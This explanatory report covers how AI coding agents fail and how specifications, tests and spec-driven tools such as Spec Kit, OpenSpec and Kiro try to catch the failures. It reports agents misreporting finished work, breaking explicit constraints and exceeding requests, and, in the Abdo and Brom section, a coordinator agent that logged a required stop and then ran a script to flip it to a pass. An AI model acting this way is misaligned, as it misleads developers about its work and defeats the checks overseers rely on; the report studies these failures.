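# Making AI coding agents reliable: specifications, documentation, tests and diagnostic tools

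## What coding agents do and how their code goes wrong

An AI coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which it uses to read files, edit code and run commands until it judges a task done. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the open-source OpenCode. Developers give agents bugs to fix and features to add, and often look at the result only after the agent has stopped. All of these agents often write code that looks right but isn't. The code follows the style of the surrounding files and the agent summarizes it confidently, so developers find the fault only later.

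Developers try to prevent or catch such faults, mostly with methods that predate coding agents. They write down what the software must do before the agent starts. They also keep a file of standing instructions with the code, supply documentation for the libraries the agent will use, and give it tests to run. Compilers report errors without running the program, and language servers show how parts of the code refer to each other. For some critical code, developers also prove mathematically that it meets its specification.

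### The loop, on one small bug

The *model* only takes in text and produces text. The *agent software* is the ordinary program around it, which supplies tools, instructions and limits. At each turn, the agent software sends the model the developer's request, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far. If the model's reply contains a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file, the agent software carries it out, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. If the reply contains no tool call, the loop ends and the reply is the agent's final message to the developer.

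Take a real bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django used to accept usernames that ended in a line break. It checked each name against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `^` marks the start of the name, the brackets list the permitted characters and `$` marks the end. But in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break, so "alice" plus a line break got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the fix: replace `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, in two places, one for ASCII names and one for Unicode names. An agent might get there like this:

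1. It searches the code for "UsernameValidator" and opens the file that contains the two patterns.
2. It writes a short script that passes "alice" plus a line break to the validator, and runs it. No error appears, which confirms the bug.
3. It edits both patterns.
4. It runs the script again and gets a validation error, as it should. Then it runs Django's existing tests for user accounts.
5. The tests pass, and the model writes a summary. Had one failed, the failure message would have gone into the record and the loop would have continued.

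The record has to fit in the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. This hardly matters for the username bug, but the codebases in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. An agent knows such a codebase only through the files and search results it has opened. In the paper's early experiments, Claude 2 solved 1.96% of tasks when given 13,000 tokens (word fragments) of code but only 1.22% when given 50,000, even though the larger selection more often contained the files that needed editing. Models have improved enormously since then, but the choice of what to show them remains.

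A *specification* is a written statement of what software must do. The agent works from it, and someone can check the agent's code against it. Here the specification is one line, the title of the bug report: "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". A developer can derive an *acceptance criterion* from it, a condition that must hold before the work counts as finished. For example, both validators must reject "alice" plus a line break. The *test harness* is the tests, input data and scripts that run the program and report whether it behaves as required. It includes the *test oracle*, which decides whether an output is correct. The oracle can be an expected value, a reference program or a stated property. In step 4, it is the expectation of a validation error.

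A harness can run perfectly while its oracle checks the wrong thing or checks too little. The agent's own decision to stop is also a poor oracle. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs over 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in every trial, but according to an external oracle it had solved the task in 44% of them.

### Four ways the work fails

Even the username bug leaves room for four different failures.

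- **The agent misreads the request.** It silently strips the line break when the developer wanted Django to reject the name.
- **The agent uses a library wrongly.** The original bug was of this sort: `$` does not mean in Python what the pattern's author evidently took it to mean.
- **The agent breaks something that worked.** It retypes the pattern without the plus sign, and Django starts refusing names that contain one. This is a *regression*.
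- **The tests pass and the requirement is unmet.** The agent repairs the ASCII pattern and overlooks the Unicode one, and no existing test tries a line break.

It is hard to establish how common these failures are in practice, because most studies of them use prepared tasks with no developer present. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead studied logs of real work that developers had made public, covering 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed nearly half of these for lack of evidence in the log, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and accepted 93%. The model then labelled each episode, sometimes with more than one category, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

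| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| Agent misread what the developer meant | 26.95% |
| Agent misreported the state of its work | 22.58% |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project or the problem | 11.56% |
| Agent went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Malformed commands or tool calls | 2.87% |

Misreading is the easiest of the four failures to find here. When one developer asked "could we paginate?", the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. That was a plausible reading, but the developer meant separate pages with a way to move between them. In 44% of the misread episodes, the request didn't specify something important, which suggests that a fuller specification would have prevented many of them.

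Library misuse and regressions both fall under faulty implementation, and Tang and colleagues do not give separate figures for them. A quarter of the faulty implementations caused damage that someone had to repair, such as a broken build. In one case, a developer asked for more thorough tests, and the agent added one that expected the year 1961 where the existing function correctly returned 1936. The wrong expected value made the test suite fail.

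The fourth failure has no row of its own and shows up mostly as misreporting. In one case, a developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. When the developer tried the feature, the database returned an error because a column did not exist. Broken constraints also belong here, at least partly, because ordinary tests would miss many of them. For example, if a developer asks for a minimal database change and gets a full migration procedure, the result may well pass every test.

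*Take It From Here* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents take over existing projects. In one set of evaluations, the agents submitted 219 pieces of work, and 184 of them built correctly and passed the regression checks but failed the test for what had been requested.

Tang and colleagues could count only the problems that developers complained about in writing. The table therefore misses small bugs that developers quietly fixed in the editor, and faulty implementation is probably more common than 17.82% suggests. The developers were also volunteers who published their logs, and likely early adopters. The trend is still informative. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of problems per developer message fell, as did the share of faulty implementations, while broken constraints and misreporting made up a growing share. Agents are improving faster at writing code than at following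 instructions and reporting honestly on their work.

Where the log showed how an episode ended, the agent had corrected itself without prompting in only 3% of cases; nearly always, the developer had to object first. The rate of unprompted correction was about 20% for malformed commands. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a bad command immediately produces an error message that the loop returns to the model, while a misread request produces none.

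### How benchmarks score an agent

Most published success rates for coding agents are based on the method of SWE-bench. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests on the code before and after the fix. A *fail-to-pass* test, which fails before the fix and passes after it, checks that the bug is gone. A *pass-to-pass* test, which passes both times, checks that nothing else broke. They discarded candidates without a fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294 tasks.

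The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, but it can't see the tests. When it has finished, a script applies its change and runs one or more fail-to-pass tests and a median of 51 others. Every test must pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that causes a regression and no valid fix at all therefore count equally as failures. The *resolution rate* is the share of tasks in which every test passes.

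In 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. The older versions of the benchmark are now largely too easy to be useful for measuring the strongest models. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had vetted for OpenAI, the top score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that one of its models kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Models had also seen some of the answers in training. For example, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for the username task when given only the task's identifier.

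OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. Scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, as in the earlier benchmark. Others had tests that covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass, so the fourth failure also occurs in the benchmark's own tests.

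### Why a high success rate can still be unreliable

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks, and a developer gives it ten tasks. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty tasks, it is about 12%. To have a 90% chance of succeeding at all ten, the agent would need to succeed at each one about 99% of the time.

Real failures tend to cluster, so treating them as independent is a strong assumption. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 82.4% of programming tasks on a single attempt. If attempts at the same task were independent, three in a row would succeed 56% of the time, but the measured figure was 68.8%. So some tasks are reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard. That makes a clean run more likely, but it also makes retrying less useful. At least one of the three attempts succeeded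 in 93.5% of cases, compared with the more than 99% expected if attempts were independent. Ten different tasks in one codebase probably cluster as well. Tang and colleagues found trouble in 52% of sessions that followed a troubled session in the same repository, and in 34% of the others. The true chance that all ten tasks succeed is therefore somewhere between 35% and 90%.

The same arithmetic applies within a single task that has many requirements, so an agent's average score can be much higher than its rate of full success. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Stripe, the payments company, tested agents on payment integrations, the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 difficult tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score,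 67.3% with partial credit included. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

The gap is widest on tasks that most resemble a real job. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 assignments in 101 real repositories, each set in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts from a short handoff note and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code on average (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only seven and eight of the 101 assignments.

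A language model plays the colleagues, and real colleagues might be more or less forthcoming. The result may also become outdated quickly. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates workdays that involve office work but no software project. Claude Fable 5.2 fully completed 69.6% of them, though 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

Some of the shortfall in SWE-CoWork came from failing to gather information. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Also, 255 of the 826 requirements it reported as done failed their tests.

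Xuan reports an experiment that gave two models all the requirements at the start. The share of fail-to-pass tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but the number of assignments they completed did not change.

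## Writing a specification with Spec Kit, OpenSpec and Kiro

In spec-driven development, a developer decides on a specification before an agent writes any code, then uses it to direct and check the agent's work. The specification is usually prose in a Markdown file, kept in the repository with the code. The three best-known tools for this are Spec Kit from GitHub, OpenSpec from Fission AI, and Kiro from Amazon Web Services. Spec Kit and OpenSpec are open source and add commands and templates to whatever agent software a developer already uses. Kiro is separate agent software with its own code editor.

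A specification is mainly meant to keep an agent from misreading a request that leaves out something important. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, which announced Spec Kit, gives the example "add photo sharing to my app". The model has to guess at everything the developer didn't mention, such as file formats, size limits and who may see a photo. Most of the guesses will be reasonable and some will be wrong, and the developer may not find out which until much of the code has been written.

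### From request to code

All three tools divide the work into steps, and each step produces something that the agent reads in the next.

1. **Requirements.** The developer describes the feature in a few sentences. The agent expands them into a list of what the software must do, including what happens when something goes wrong. The file is `spec.md` in Spec Kit and OpenSpec, and `requirements.md` in Kiro.
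2. **Design.** The developer names any technologies and constraints, and the agent writes a technical plan with components, data models and interfaces. Spec Kit calls it `plan.md`; the other two call it `design.md`.
3. **Tasks.** The agent breaks the plan into pieces small enough to build and test separately, and lists them in `tasks.md`. GitHub's example of a good task is an endpoint that registers users and validates the format of their email address. "Build authentication" would be too big.
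4. **Implementation.** The agent works through the tasks and the developer reviews the changes.
5. **Validation.** The developer, the agent or a set of tests compares the finished code with the requirements.

Spec Kit starts each project with a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every change. OpenSpec starts each change with a short proposal that gives the change's purpose and scope.

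So the agent drafts nearly everything, while the developer supplies the intention and corrects the drafts. The tools differ in how firmly they make the developer stop and read. Kiro is the strictest by default. In Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the agent writes the design only after the developer has confirmed the requirements. But Kiro's *Feature Specs* also describes a Quick Spec mode, which asks its questions at the start and then runs straight through to the task list. In Spec Kit the developer starts each step with a command, so there is a natural pause before each one. In OpenSpec a single command drafts all the documents, and nothing forces the developer to read them before the agent starts coding. (The command has been `/openspec-propose` since version 2.0 in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Fission AI Release Notes* (2026). Older tutorials use `/opsx:propose`, which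 no longer exists.)

Skipping reading the specification is risky because the same agent often writes the specification, the code and the tests. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) that one misunderstanding can then spread to all three. When that happens, the tests pass and the code matches the specification even though the feature is wrong, and only a person who reads the requirements can notice the mistake.

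Validation is the least developed of the five steps. OpenSpec's `validate` command checks the form of the document, not the code. For example, it warns if a scenario lacks a condition or an expected result. In a separate, optional step, the agent compares the code with the specification. Spec Kit's `analyze` command looks for inconsistencies among the documents before implementation. After it, as GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* explains, `converge` looks for gaps and adds tasks to fill them. The developer repeats the last two steps until no gaps remain. In these comparisons a language model is the test oracle, and it can miss the same things it missed while coding. Kiro can instead derive property-based tests from the requirements. Each test generates many inputs and checks that a stated property holds for all of them.

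### What remains when the feature is finished

OpenSpec separates how the software behaves now from what someone proposes to change. For a photo feature the files would look like this:

```
openspec/
  specs/
    photos/spec.md              current behavior
  changes/
    add-photo-upload/
      proposal.md
      design.md
      tasks.md
      specs/photos/spec.md      requirements to add, modify or remove
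```

The second `spec.md` is a *delta*, which lists only the differences. In an example from OpenSpec's *Concepts*, an app ends a session after 30 minutes without activity, and a developer wants 15. The delta contains the new requirement under the heading "MODIFIED Requirements", with a note of the old value. When the developer archives the finished change, OpenSpec replaces the old requirement in the lasting specification and moves the change folder, with its proposal and design, to a dated archive. Developers can then find the current limit in one file and the reasons for the change in the archive. Deltas also suit existing software, because a developer can specify one change to a large app without first documenting the rest of it.

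Spec Kit creates a numbered folder for each change request, such as `specs/001-photo-upload/`, which holds `spec.md`, `plan.md` and `tasks.md`. If a later request raises the upload size limit, it normally gets a new folder, and the repository then contains two specifications with different limits. GitHub tells teams to decide in advance how to handle this. They can treat finished folders as a historical record, maintain `spec.md` as an up-to-date contract, or update the documents with what they learn during coding and then reconcile them.

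Kiro keeps its three files in one folder per feature. To change the feature, the developer edits `requirements.md` and asks Kiro to update the design and the tasks to match. Earlier versions remain only in the version control history.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the tools' documentation and measured the specifications in 266 active public repositories. The lengths in the last row cover only the requirements file; the design and task files add to that length.

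| | Spec Kit | OpenSpec | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specification covers | A change request | A part of the system, plus a record of each change | A feature |
| Approval | Developer starts each step | None required | Between phases, except in Quick Spec |
| After completion | Team decides | Lasting specification updated, change archived | Same files edited again |
| Checking the code | On request | On request | Optional tests derived from the requirements |
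| Median length | 1,286 words | 527 words (lasting), 292 (archived change) | 877 words |

In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025), an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts such approaches into three levels. In *spec-first* development, the specification guides only one task. In *spec-anchored* development, the team keeps the specification and edits it whenever the feature changes. In *spec-as-source* development, people edit the specification and never the code.

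The last level already works in parts of the car industry. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes engineers who model engine control as block diagrams in Simulink and generate C code that nobody edits by hand. But they use a certified generator, whose output reliably matches the diagrams. Böckeler tried the same idea with Tessl, which uses a language model to generate each code file from a specification, and got different code from the same specification on different runs. She could get more repeatable results by making the specification more and more specific, but then she faced the old difficulty of writing a complete and unambiguous one.

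Böckeler tested Kiro and Spec Kit in September 2025 and judged both to be spec-first in practice. She did not test OpenSpec, whose lasting specifications are clearly meant to be spec-anchored. Kiro's files can now serve that way too, if developers keep editing them. But a specification can still become outdated. If an urgent fix changes the session limit in the code and nobody updates the specification, the next agent to read it will work from the wrong number. Piskala proposes deriving tests from the specification and running them on every change, so that a test fails when the code and the specification disagree.

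### Specifying a photo upload

Piskala turns the vague request for photo sharing into four statements:

- Users can upload photos in JPEG or PNG format, up to 10 MB each.
- The app keeps the photos in S3, Amazon's file storage service, under names that start with the user's ID.
- A photo can be deleted only by the person who uploaded it.
- On upload, the app resizes each photo to a maximum dimension of 1024 pixels.

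This is much better than "add photo sharing to my app", and Piskala considers it enough for the agent to write code that matches the developer's intent. Piskala also writes that controlled studies have shown that specifications refined by people reduce errors by up to 50%. Piskala's sources for this are an InfoQ article and a post on Red Hat's developer site, so the figure should not count as a measurement.

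A good next step is to rewrite the statements in a fixed sentence form. Kiro uses one called EARS. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce introduced it in 2009 in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, because requirements in free prose are imprecise and their faults carry over into later stages of a project. LLM-Coding's *EARS-Requirements* lists the five basic patterns. The photo examples here are new.

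| Used for | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something always true | The app shall… | The app shall let only the uploader delete a photo. |
| An event | When…, the app shall… | When a user uploads a photo, the app shall resize it to a maximum dimension of 1024 pixels. |
| Something unwanted | If…, then the app shall… | If the file is larger than 10 MB, then the app shall reject it. |
| A continuing state | While…, the app shall… | While an upload is unfinished, the app shall hide the photo from other users. |
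| An optional feature | Where…, the app shall… | Where moderation is switched on, the app shall hold new photos for approval. |

The patterns make the writer name both the trigger and the response. The "if" pattern is especially useful because people tend to describe only what happens when everything goes well. Piskala's statements set a limit of 10 MB but leave open whether the app should reject a larger file, compress it or cut it off partway.

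This first draft adds error cases, a list of exclusions, and acceptance criteria in the "given, when, then" form that OpenSpec uses for its scenarios. It leaves out S3 for now.

```
# Photo upload

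## Requirements
R1. WHEN a signed-in user uploads a JPEG or PNG file of up to 10 MB,
    the app SHALL save it as that user's photo.
R2. WHEN the app saves a photo, the app SHALL resize it to a maximum
    dimension of 1024 pixels.
R3. IF the file is neither JPEG nor PNG, THEN the app SHALL save nothing
    and show "Please choose a JPEG or PNG file."
R4. IF the file is larger than 10 MB, THEN the app SHALL save nothing
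    and show "Please choose a file of up to 10 MB."
R5. WHEN the uploader deletes a photo, the app SHALL remove it.
R6. IF anyone else tries to delete a photo, THEN the app SHALL refuse
    and keep the photo.

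## Acceptance criteria
A1. GIVEN a JPEG of 4000 x 3000 pixels, WHEN Ana uploads it,
    THEN the longer side of the saved photo is 1024 pixels.
A2. GIVEN a JPEG of 12 MB, WHEN Ana uploads it,
    THEN she sees the message in R4 and has no new photo.
A3. GIVEN a photo that Ana uploaded, WHEN Ben tries to delete it,
    THEN the app refuses and Ana can still open the photo.

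## Out of scope
Video, albums, comments, and editing a photo after upload.
```

The exclusions keep the agent from adding things nobody asked for. The criteria are examples with specific values, so a person or a test can check each one.

Kiro's documentation describes requirements in the EARS form as "unambiguous". That is too optimistic. The form settles how the parts of a sentence relate, but the words that fill it can still be vague. This draft leaves at least these questions open:

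- **What happens to a small image?** A photo of 600 × 400 pixels could stay as it is, or the app could enlarge it to 1024 pixels and make it blurry. R2 permits both.
- **Does the app keep the image's proportions?** A photo of 4000 × 3000 pixels could become 1024 × 768. It could also come out squashed or cropped to a square of 1024 × 1024, and A1 would still pass.
- **When is a file one byte too large?** Some software counts 10 MB as 10,000,000 bytes and some as 10,485,760. A2 can't tell the two apart, because a 12 MB file is too large either way.
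- **What makes a file a JPEG?** The app could look at the file's name or at its contents. If it trusts the name, a user can upload any file by renaming it.
- **Who can see a photo?** The original request was for photo *sharing*, and neither Piskala's four statements nor this draft mentions any way to share.

The last gap is the most serious, and it is easy to overlook once the rest is so precise. Spec Kit's `clarify` command and Kiro's Analyze Requirements feature have the agent look for such gaps, but only the developer can supply the answers. Suppose the developer decides that the app keeps proportions, never enlarges an image and counts 10 MB as 10,000,000 bytes. R2 then becomes:

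```
R2. IF either side of an uploaded photo is longer than 1024 pixels,
    THEN the app SHALL shrink the photo, keeping its proportions,
    until the longer side is 1024 pixels.
    Otherwise the app SHALL keep its original dimensions.
```

A1 and A2 need sharper values too, and as tests in Python they might look like this:

```python
def test_shrinking_keeps_proportions():
    result = upload(make_jpeg(width=4000, height=3000), user="ana")
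    assert result.photo.size == (1024, 768)

def test_size_limit_is_exact():
    largest_allowed = make_jpeg(n_bytes=10_000_000)
    one_byte_over = make_jpeg(n_bytes=10_000_001)
    assert upload(largest_allowed, user="ana").accepted
    assert not upload(one_byte_over, user="ana").accepted
```

The test harness must supply two helper functions. `make_jpeg` creates a valid image with the given dimensions or file size, and `upload` sends it through the app as a user would. The first test fails if the app squashes or crops the photo. The second test needs both of its checks because an app that counted 10 MB as 10,485,760 bytes would pass the first, and an app that rejected every file would pass the second. A further test should cover the 600 × 400 image.

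Piskala suggests adding detail only where two readers could reasonably understand a requirement differently. The questions above meet that standard, but the exact wording of the error messages probably doesn't, unless the app has to match an existing style.

### Should a specification say how to build the software?

Piskala's statement about S3 differs from the other three because users can't tell where the app stores their photos. According to OpenSpec's documentation, a detail probably doesn't belong in the specification if a developer could change it without changing any behavior visible from outside. By that test, S3 belongs in the design file, along with class names, libraries and the order of the work. But a rule that photos must not leave the European Union would belong in the specification, because someone outside the project imposes it.

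The main argument for this separation is that implementation details go out of date sooner than a description of what to build. If a developer renames a function, any specification that mentions it becomes wrong, even though the software behaves as before. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a specification with more implementation detail goes stale sooner. GitHub also argues that a stable statement of what to build lets a team try several implementations of it. Too much detail can also tie the agent to a poor solution. Piskala warns that a specification that reads like code is too detailed.

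There are also good arguments on the other side. An agent can't infer the error codes of a company's internal services or a team's conventions, so somebody has to write them down. Developers also add instructions when they doubt that the agent would find a sound approach by itself, although better models may make some of these unnecessary. More fundamentally, the design can change the requirements. If resizing takes ten seconds, for instance, the specification needs a new requirement for what the user sees in the meantime. For projects with strict limits on speed or compliance, Kiro has a design-first mode in which the agent derives feasible requirements from a technical design. While using Spec Kit, Böckeler was often unsure whether a detail belonged in the functional part yet, and she doubts that the profession has ever been good at separating functional from technical details.

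Sometimes a name in the code is a requirement, as `get_annotation` was in the flawed SWE-bench task. If other programs or tests call a function by name, that name belongs in the specification.

All three tools provide a design file, so the agent can receive the technical detail whether it is in that file or in the specification. The choice of file matters mostly when the specification will outlive the change. A developer who plans to discard the specification can include technical detail in it with little harm, and many developers do include it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend marking the implementation sections of a lasting specification as applying only to the current change.

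### Too much paper, and waterfall again

Böckeler's other objections come from using the tools on real code. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four "user stories" (short statements of what a user wants and why) with a total of 16 acceptance criteria. She tried Spec Kit on a medium-sized feature, a window that summarized data from an existing dashboard. It overwhelmed her with many long files that repeated one another and the existing code, and she would rather review code than files like these. She never finished the feature, and thought she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time it took to generate and review the documents.

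The documents also gave her less control than they seemed to. During planning, Spec Kit had the agent research the existing code, and the agent correctly described several classes. Later it mistook these descriptions for new requirements and wrote the classes a second time. In other cases it went much too far in following an instruction.

This was one experienced developer's trial of early versions, and the makers have addressed some of the objections. Kiro now has a separate workflow for bug fixes. OpenSpec's *Core Concepts at a Glance* concedes that the procedure may not be worth it for a one-line fix. For most changes, OpenSpec recommends a short specification with a clear scope and a few acceptance checks. The objection about control is harder to answer, because agents often break explicit constraints. A longer specification gives the agent more constraints to break, and the developer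 has to find any violations not covered by tests by reading the code.

Böckeler also distrusts so much design before any code exists, which resembles *waterfall* development. In a waterfall project, the team completes the requirements before the design and the design before the code, and going back is expensive. Misunderstandings can stay hidden until people see the working software, perhaps months later. GitHub's announcement suggests a similar process by telling developers not to move on until they have fully validated the current phase. *OpenSpec*, the introductory page for Fission AI's competing tool, likewise criticizes Spec Kit for "rigid phase gates".

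Supporters reply that an agent shortens the cycle from months to minutes. Agarwal and colleagues explain that agents read ordinary language, so a developer can draft a specification in minutes in conversation with the agent that will implement it. Changing the specification later also takes little work. To raise the photo limit to 20 MB, the developer edits R1, R4 and the matching test, and the agent changes the code. OpenSpec explicitly lets developers revise any document at any time, including during implementation.

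The reply is convincing about the time it takes to write a specification, but less so about the time it takes to read one. An agent can produce a 1,300-word specification, a plan and a task list almost at once, but a developer needs much longer to check them, and rushing the check defeats its purpose. Fast drafting also doesn't reveal what users want. They may discover only after trying the photo feature that they need to crop their pictures, which the draft above excludes. The cycle is short only if each specification covers a small change and someone uses the result before the next one is written. For the photo feature, that could mean building the upload with its size limit first, trying it with real photos from a phone, and then specifying who may see them.

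## How developers use specifications in practice

Most published claims for spec-driven development come from the makers of the tools. Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, used interviews, Reddit discussions and public code repositories to compare what the makers recommend with what developers do.

The researchers interviewed 21 developers, eight of whom had built and released a spec-driven tool of their own. Interviews are useful for learning why developers do things, such as skipping the specification when fixing a bug, but these are a poor basis for estimating how common anything is because the participants volunteered and are probably keener than most. The researchers also analyzed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, which were more skeptical. They took the highest-ranked search results, so views that attracted little attention are mostly missing.

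Researchers built SpecMine, a corpus of 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories, to study what developers do rather than what they report. Developers first committed 92% of these files in 2026. Many of the repositories hold homework, one-off experiments or copies of a template, so the researchers filtered them, along with a separate collection of Kiro repositories, down to 266. Each of the 266 uses a recognizable tool and has an open-source license, at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users) and at least ten commits that touched its specifications. The files show what people wrote and roughly how often they changed it, but not why they wrote it or whether it helped.

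The filter also changed the mix of tools. Kiro's requirements files appeared in 12,497 repositories, but only 13 of those reached the final sample, compared with 165 of 8,926 for OpenSpec. Developers may give up on Kiro sooner, or its regular users may work in private repositories, which the corpus can't include. OpenSpec supplies 78.4% of the files in the sample, so the sample's percentages mostly describe projects that use OpenSpec.

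### What developers specify

The guidance for both OpenSpec and Spec Kit is to keep implementation detail out of the specification, but most users include it anyway. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify 1,000 specifications, and from the results they estimate that 77.6% of specifications contain implementation detail and 58.2% devote a section or more to it. Three quarters of the specifications with such detail name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions.

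Developers often put implementation detail in their specifications, even when they have a separate file for the design. Spec Kit provides such a file, yet 88% of its specifications devote at least one section to implementation. In the interviews, six of the eight toolmakers kept implementation detail out of their specifications, but only two of the other 13 developers did.

About 82% of the specifications describe new features and 16.5% describe bug fixes, with some documents counted under both. Developers commonly skip the specification for small changes, prototypes and urgent repairs. Eight of the interviewees decide whether to write one based on the task's size or complexity, and seven based on its risk or uncertainty. Risk seems the better guide, because a one-line change to who may delete a photo in the photo app could do more damage than a new settings page.

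### Who writes the specification and who reads it

Nearly all the interviewees had an agent draft the specification, but they differed in how closely they checked it. Seven read specifications in full, seven skimmed them or read parts, and five left most of the review to other agents. Several people reviewed a specification together only in companies.

The repositories contain few signs that anyone other than the author reads a specification. Almost all of the specification files (98.3%) have a single recorded author. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments attached to particular lines of a specification. People started only 112 discussions, in 31 of the 266 repositories. These figures probably understate how much people read specifications, since many open-source projects have only one regular developer, and colleagues may discuss a specification in a call or chat that GitHub doesn't record.

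*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) could examine authorship more closely because its students had to declare which agent produced each commit. The 18 pairs of students had one week to publish an application of at least 100,000 lines, and had to commit each specification before the code it described. They delivered 277 specifications, and the full text of one request to an agent was "you can write the spec". Agents committed 69% of the specifications, students declared only three as handwritten, and the rest have no declared origin.

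The agents' specifications looked better than those with no declared origin. Of the agents' specifications, 91% included acceptance criteria, compared with 73% of the others, and their median length was 677 words, compared with 197. A specification that looks complete is therefore weak evidence that a person has thought about it. Only a third of the students agreed that the specification was truly theirs.

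A link from the code to a specification is also weak evidence. Each commit was supposed to name the specification it implemented, and 39% of the added lines came from commits that named an existing one. In the project DeliveryFast, the figure was 100%, but 99.5% of the code was filler that the application never used, generated by a script to reach the line target. Another team rewrote its repository's history to make it look as if specifications had come first. The deadline and the line target make this an extreme case, but any developer whose manager counts specifications could take the same shortcuts.

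Developers with little time may not need to read all the code. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, eleven of the 21 interviewees set or checked the acceptance criteria or the tests themselves. Only two of those eleven described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. An association in such a small group proves little, but the researchers reasonably suggest that developers will probably benefit more from working on the acceptance criteria than from inspecting the code line by line.

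### When the agent departs from the specification

Fourteen of the 21 interviewees reported that code and specification had diverged. Sometimes the agent had departed from the specification while implementing it. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, looked for such departures in the logs of their own work with Claude Code. The logs cover nine features in seven projects, which range from a Fortran solver to books. Their workflow goes like this:

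1. The agent records the main decision, then writes a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. The user approves each document before the agent starts on the next.
2. A separate reviewer agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects.
3. For each task, a coordinating agent starts a fresh worker agent and tells it which files it may change.
4. After each group of tasks, the coordinator compares the project folder with a list of files made at the start. If any file has changed that no completed task had listed, the coordinator must stop.

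The workers mostly kept to their lists. A worker left an undeclared change in the project folder only once, and the check caught it. The coordinator was less dependable. It reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped the work in only four of those cases. Workers didn't cause most of the 11. Six came from a cloud-sync program and three from changes that the authors had requested or authorized during the work, but the rule required a stop every time. In one case the coordinator recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the entry to a pass, but the original entry survived because the script edited the wrong row.

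The coordinator ran the check and evaluated the result itself, and only its instructions required it to stop. An ordinary program could compare the files and halt the work without using a model. Abdo and Brom suggest this but did not test it.

Abdo and Brom's reviewer agent reported a problem serious enough to block approval in the first version of all four specifications whose reports survive. The most common problems were technical claims without evidence and acceptance criteria that depended on opinion. Both are worth looking for in any specification. But the reviewer gave a clean report in only five of 111 reviews, and nobody checked how many of its findings were real defects. Abdo and Brom also had no comparison runs without these controls, so their logs can't show how many faults the workflow prevented.

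### How specifications go out of date

Specifications can become outdated after urgent fixes, or when a developer updates one specification but overlooks others that the change affects. One interviewee said that a small change might be related to ten other features.

Agarwal and colleagues found that 81.5% of specification files have only one recorded commit, but this is a poor measure of how often developers update specifications. The figure includes OpenSpec's archived changes, which aren't meant to be updated, and it omits any commits made before a file was moved to the archive. OpenSpec's lasting specifications are a fairer test, and 47% of those have one commit while 30% have three or more. A file with one commit may still be accurate if the behavior it describes hasn't changed. Measuring how often specifications go out of date would require comparing them with the code at several points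 in time.

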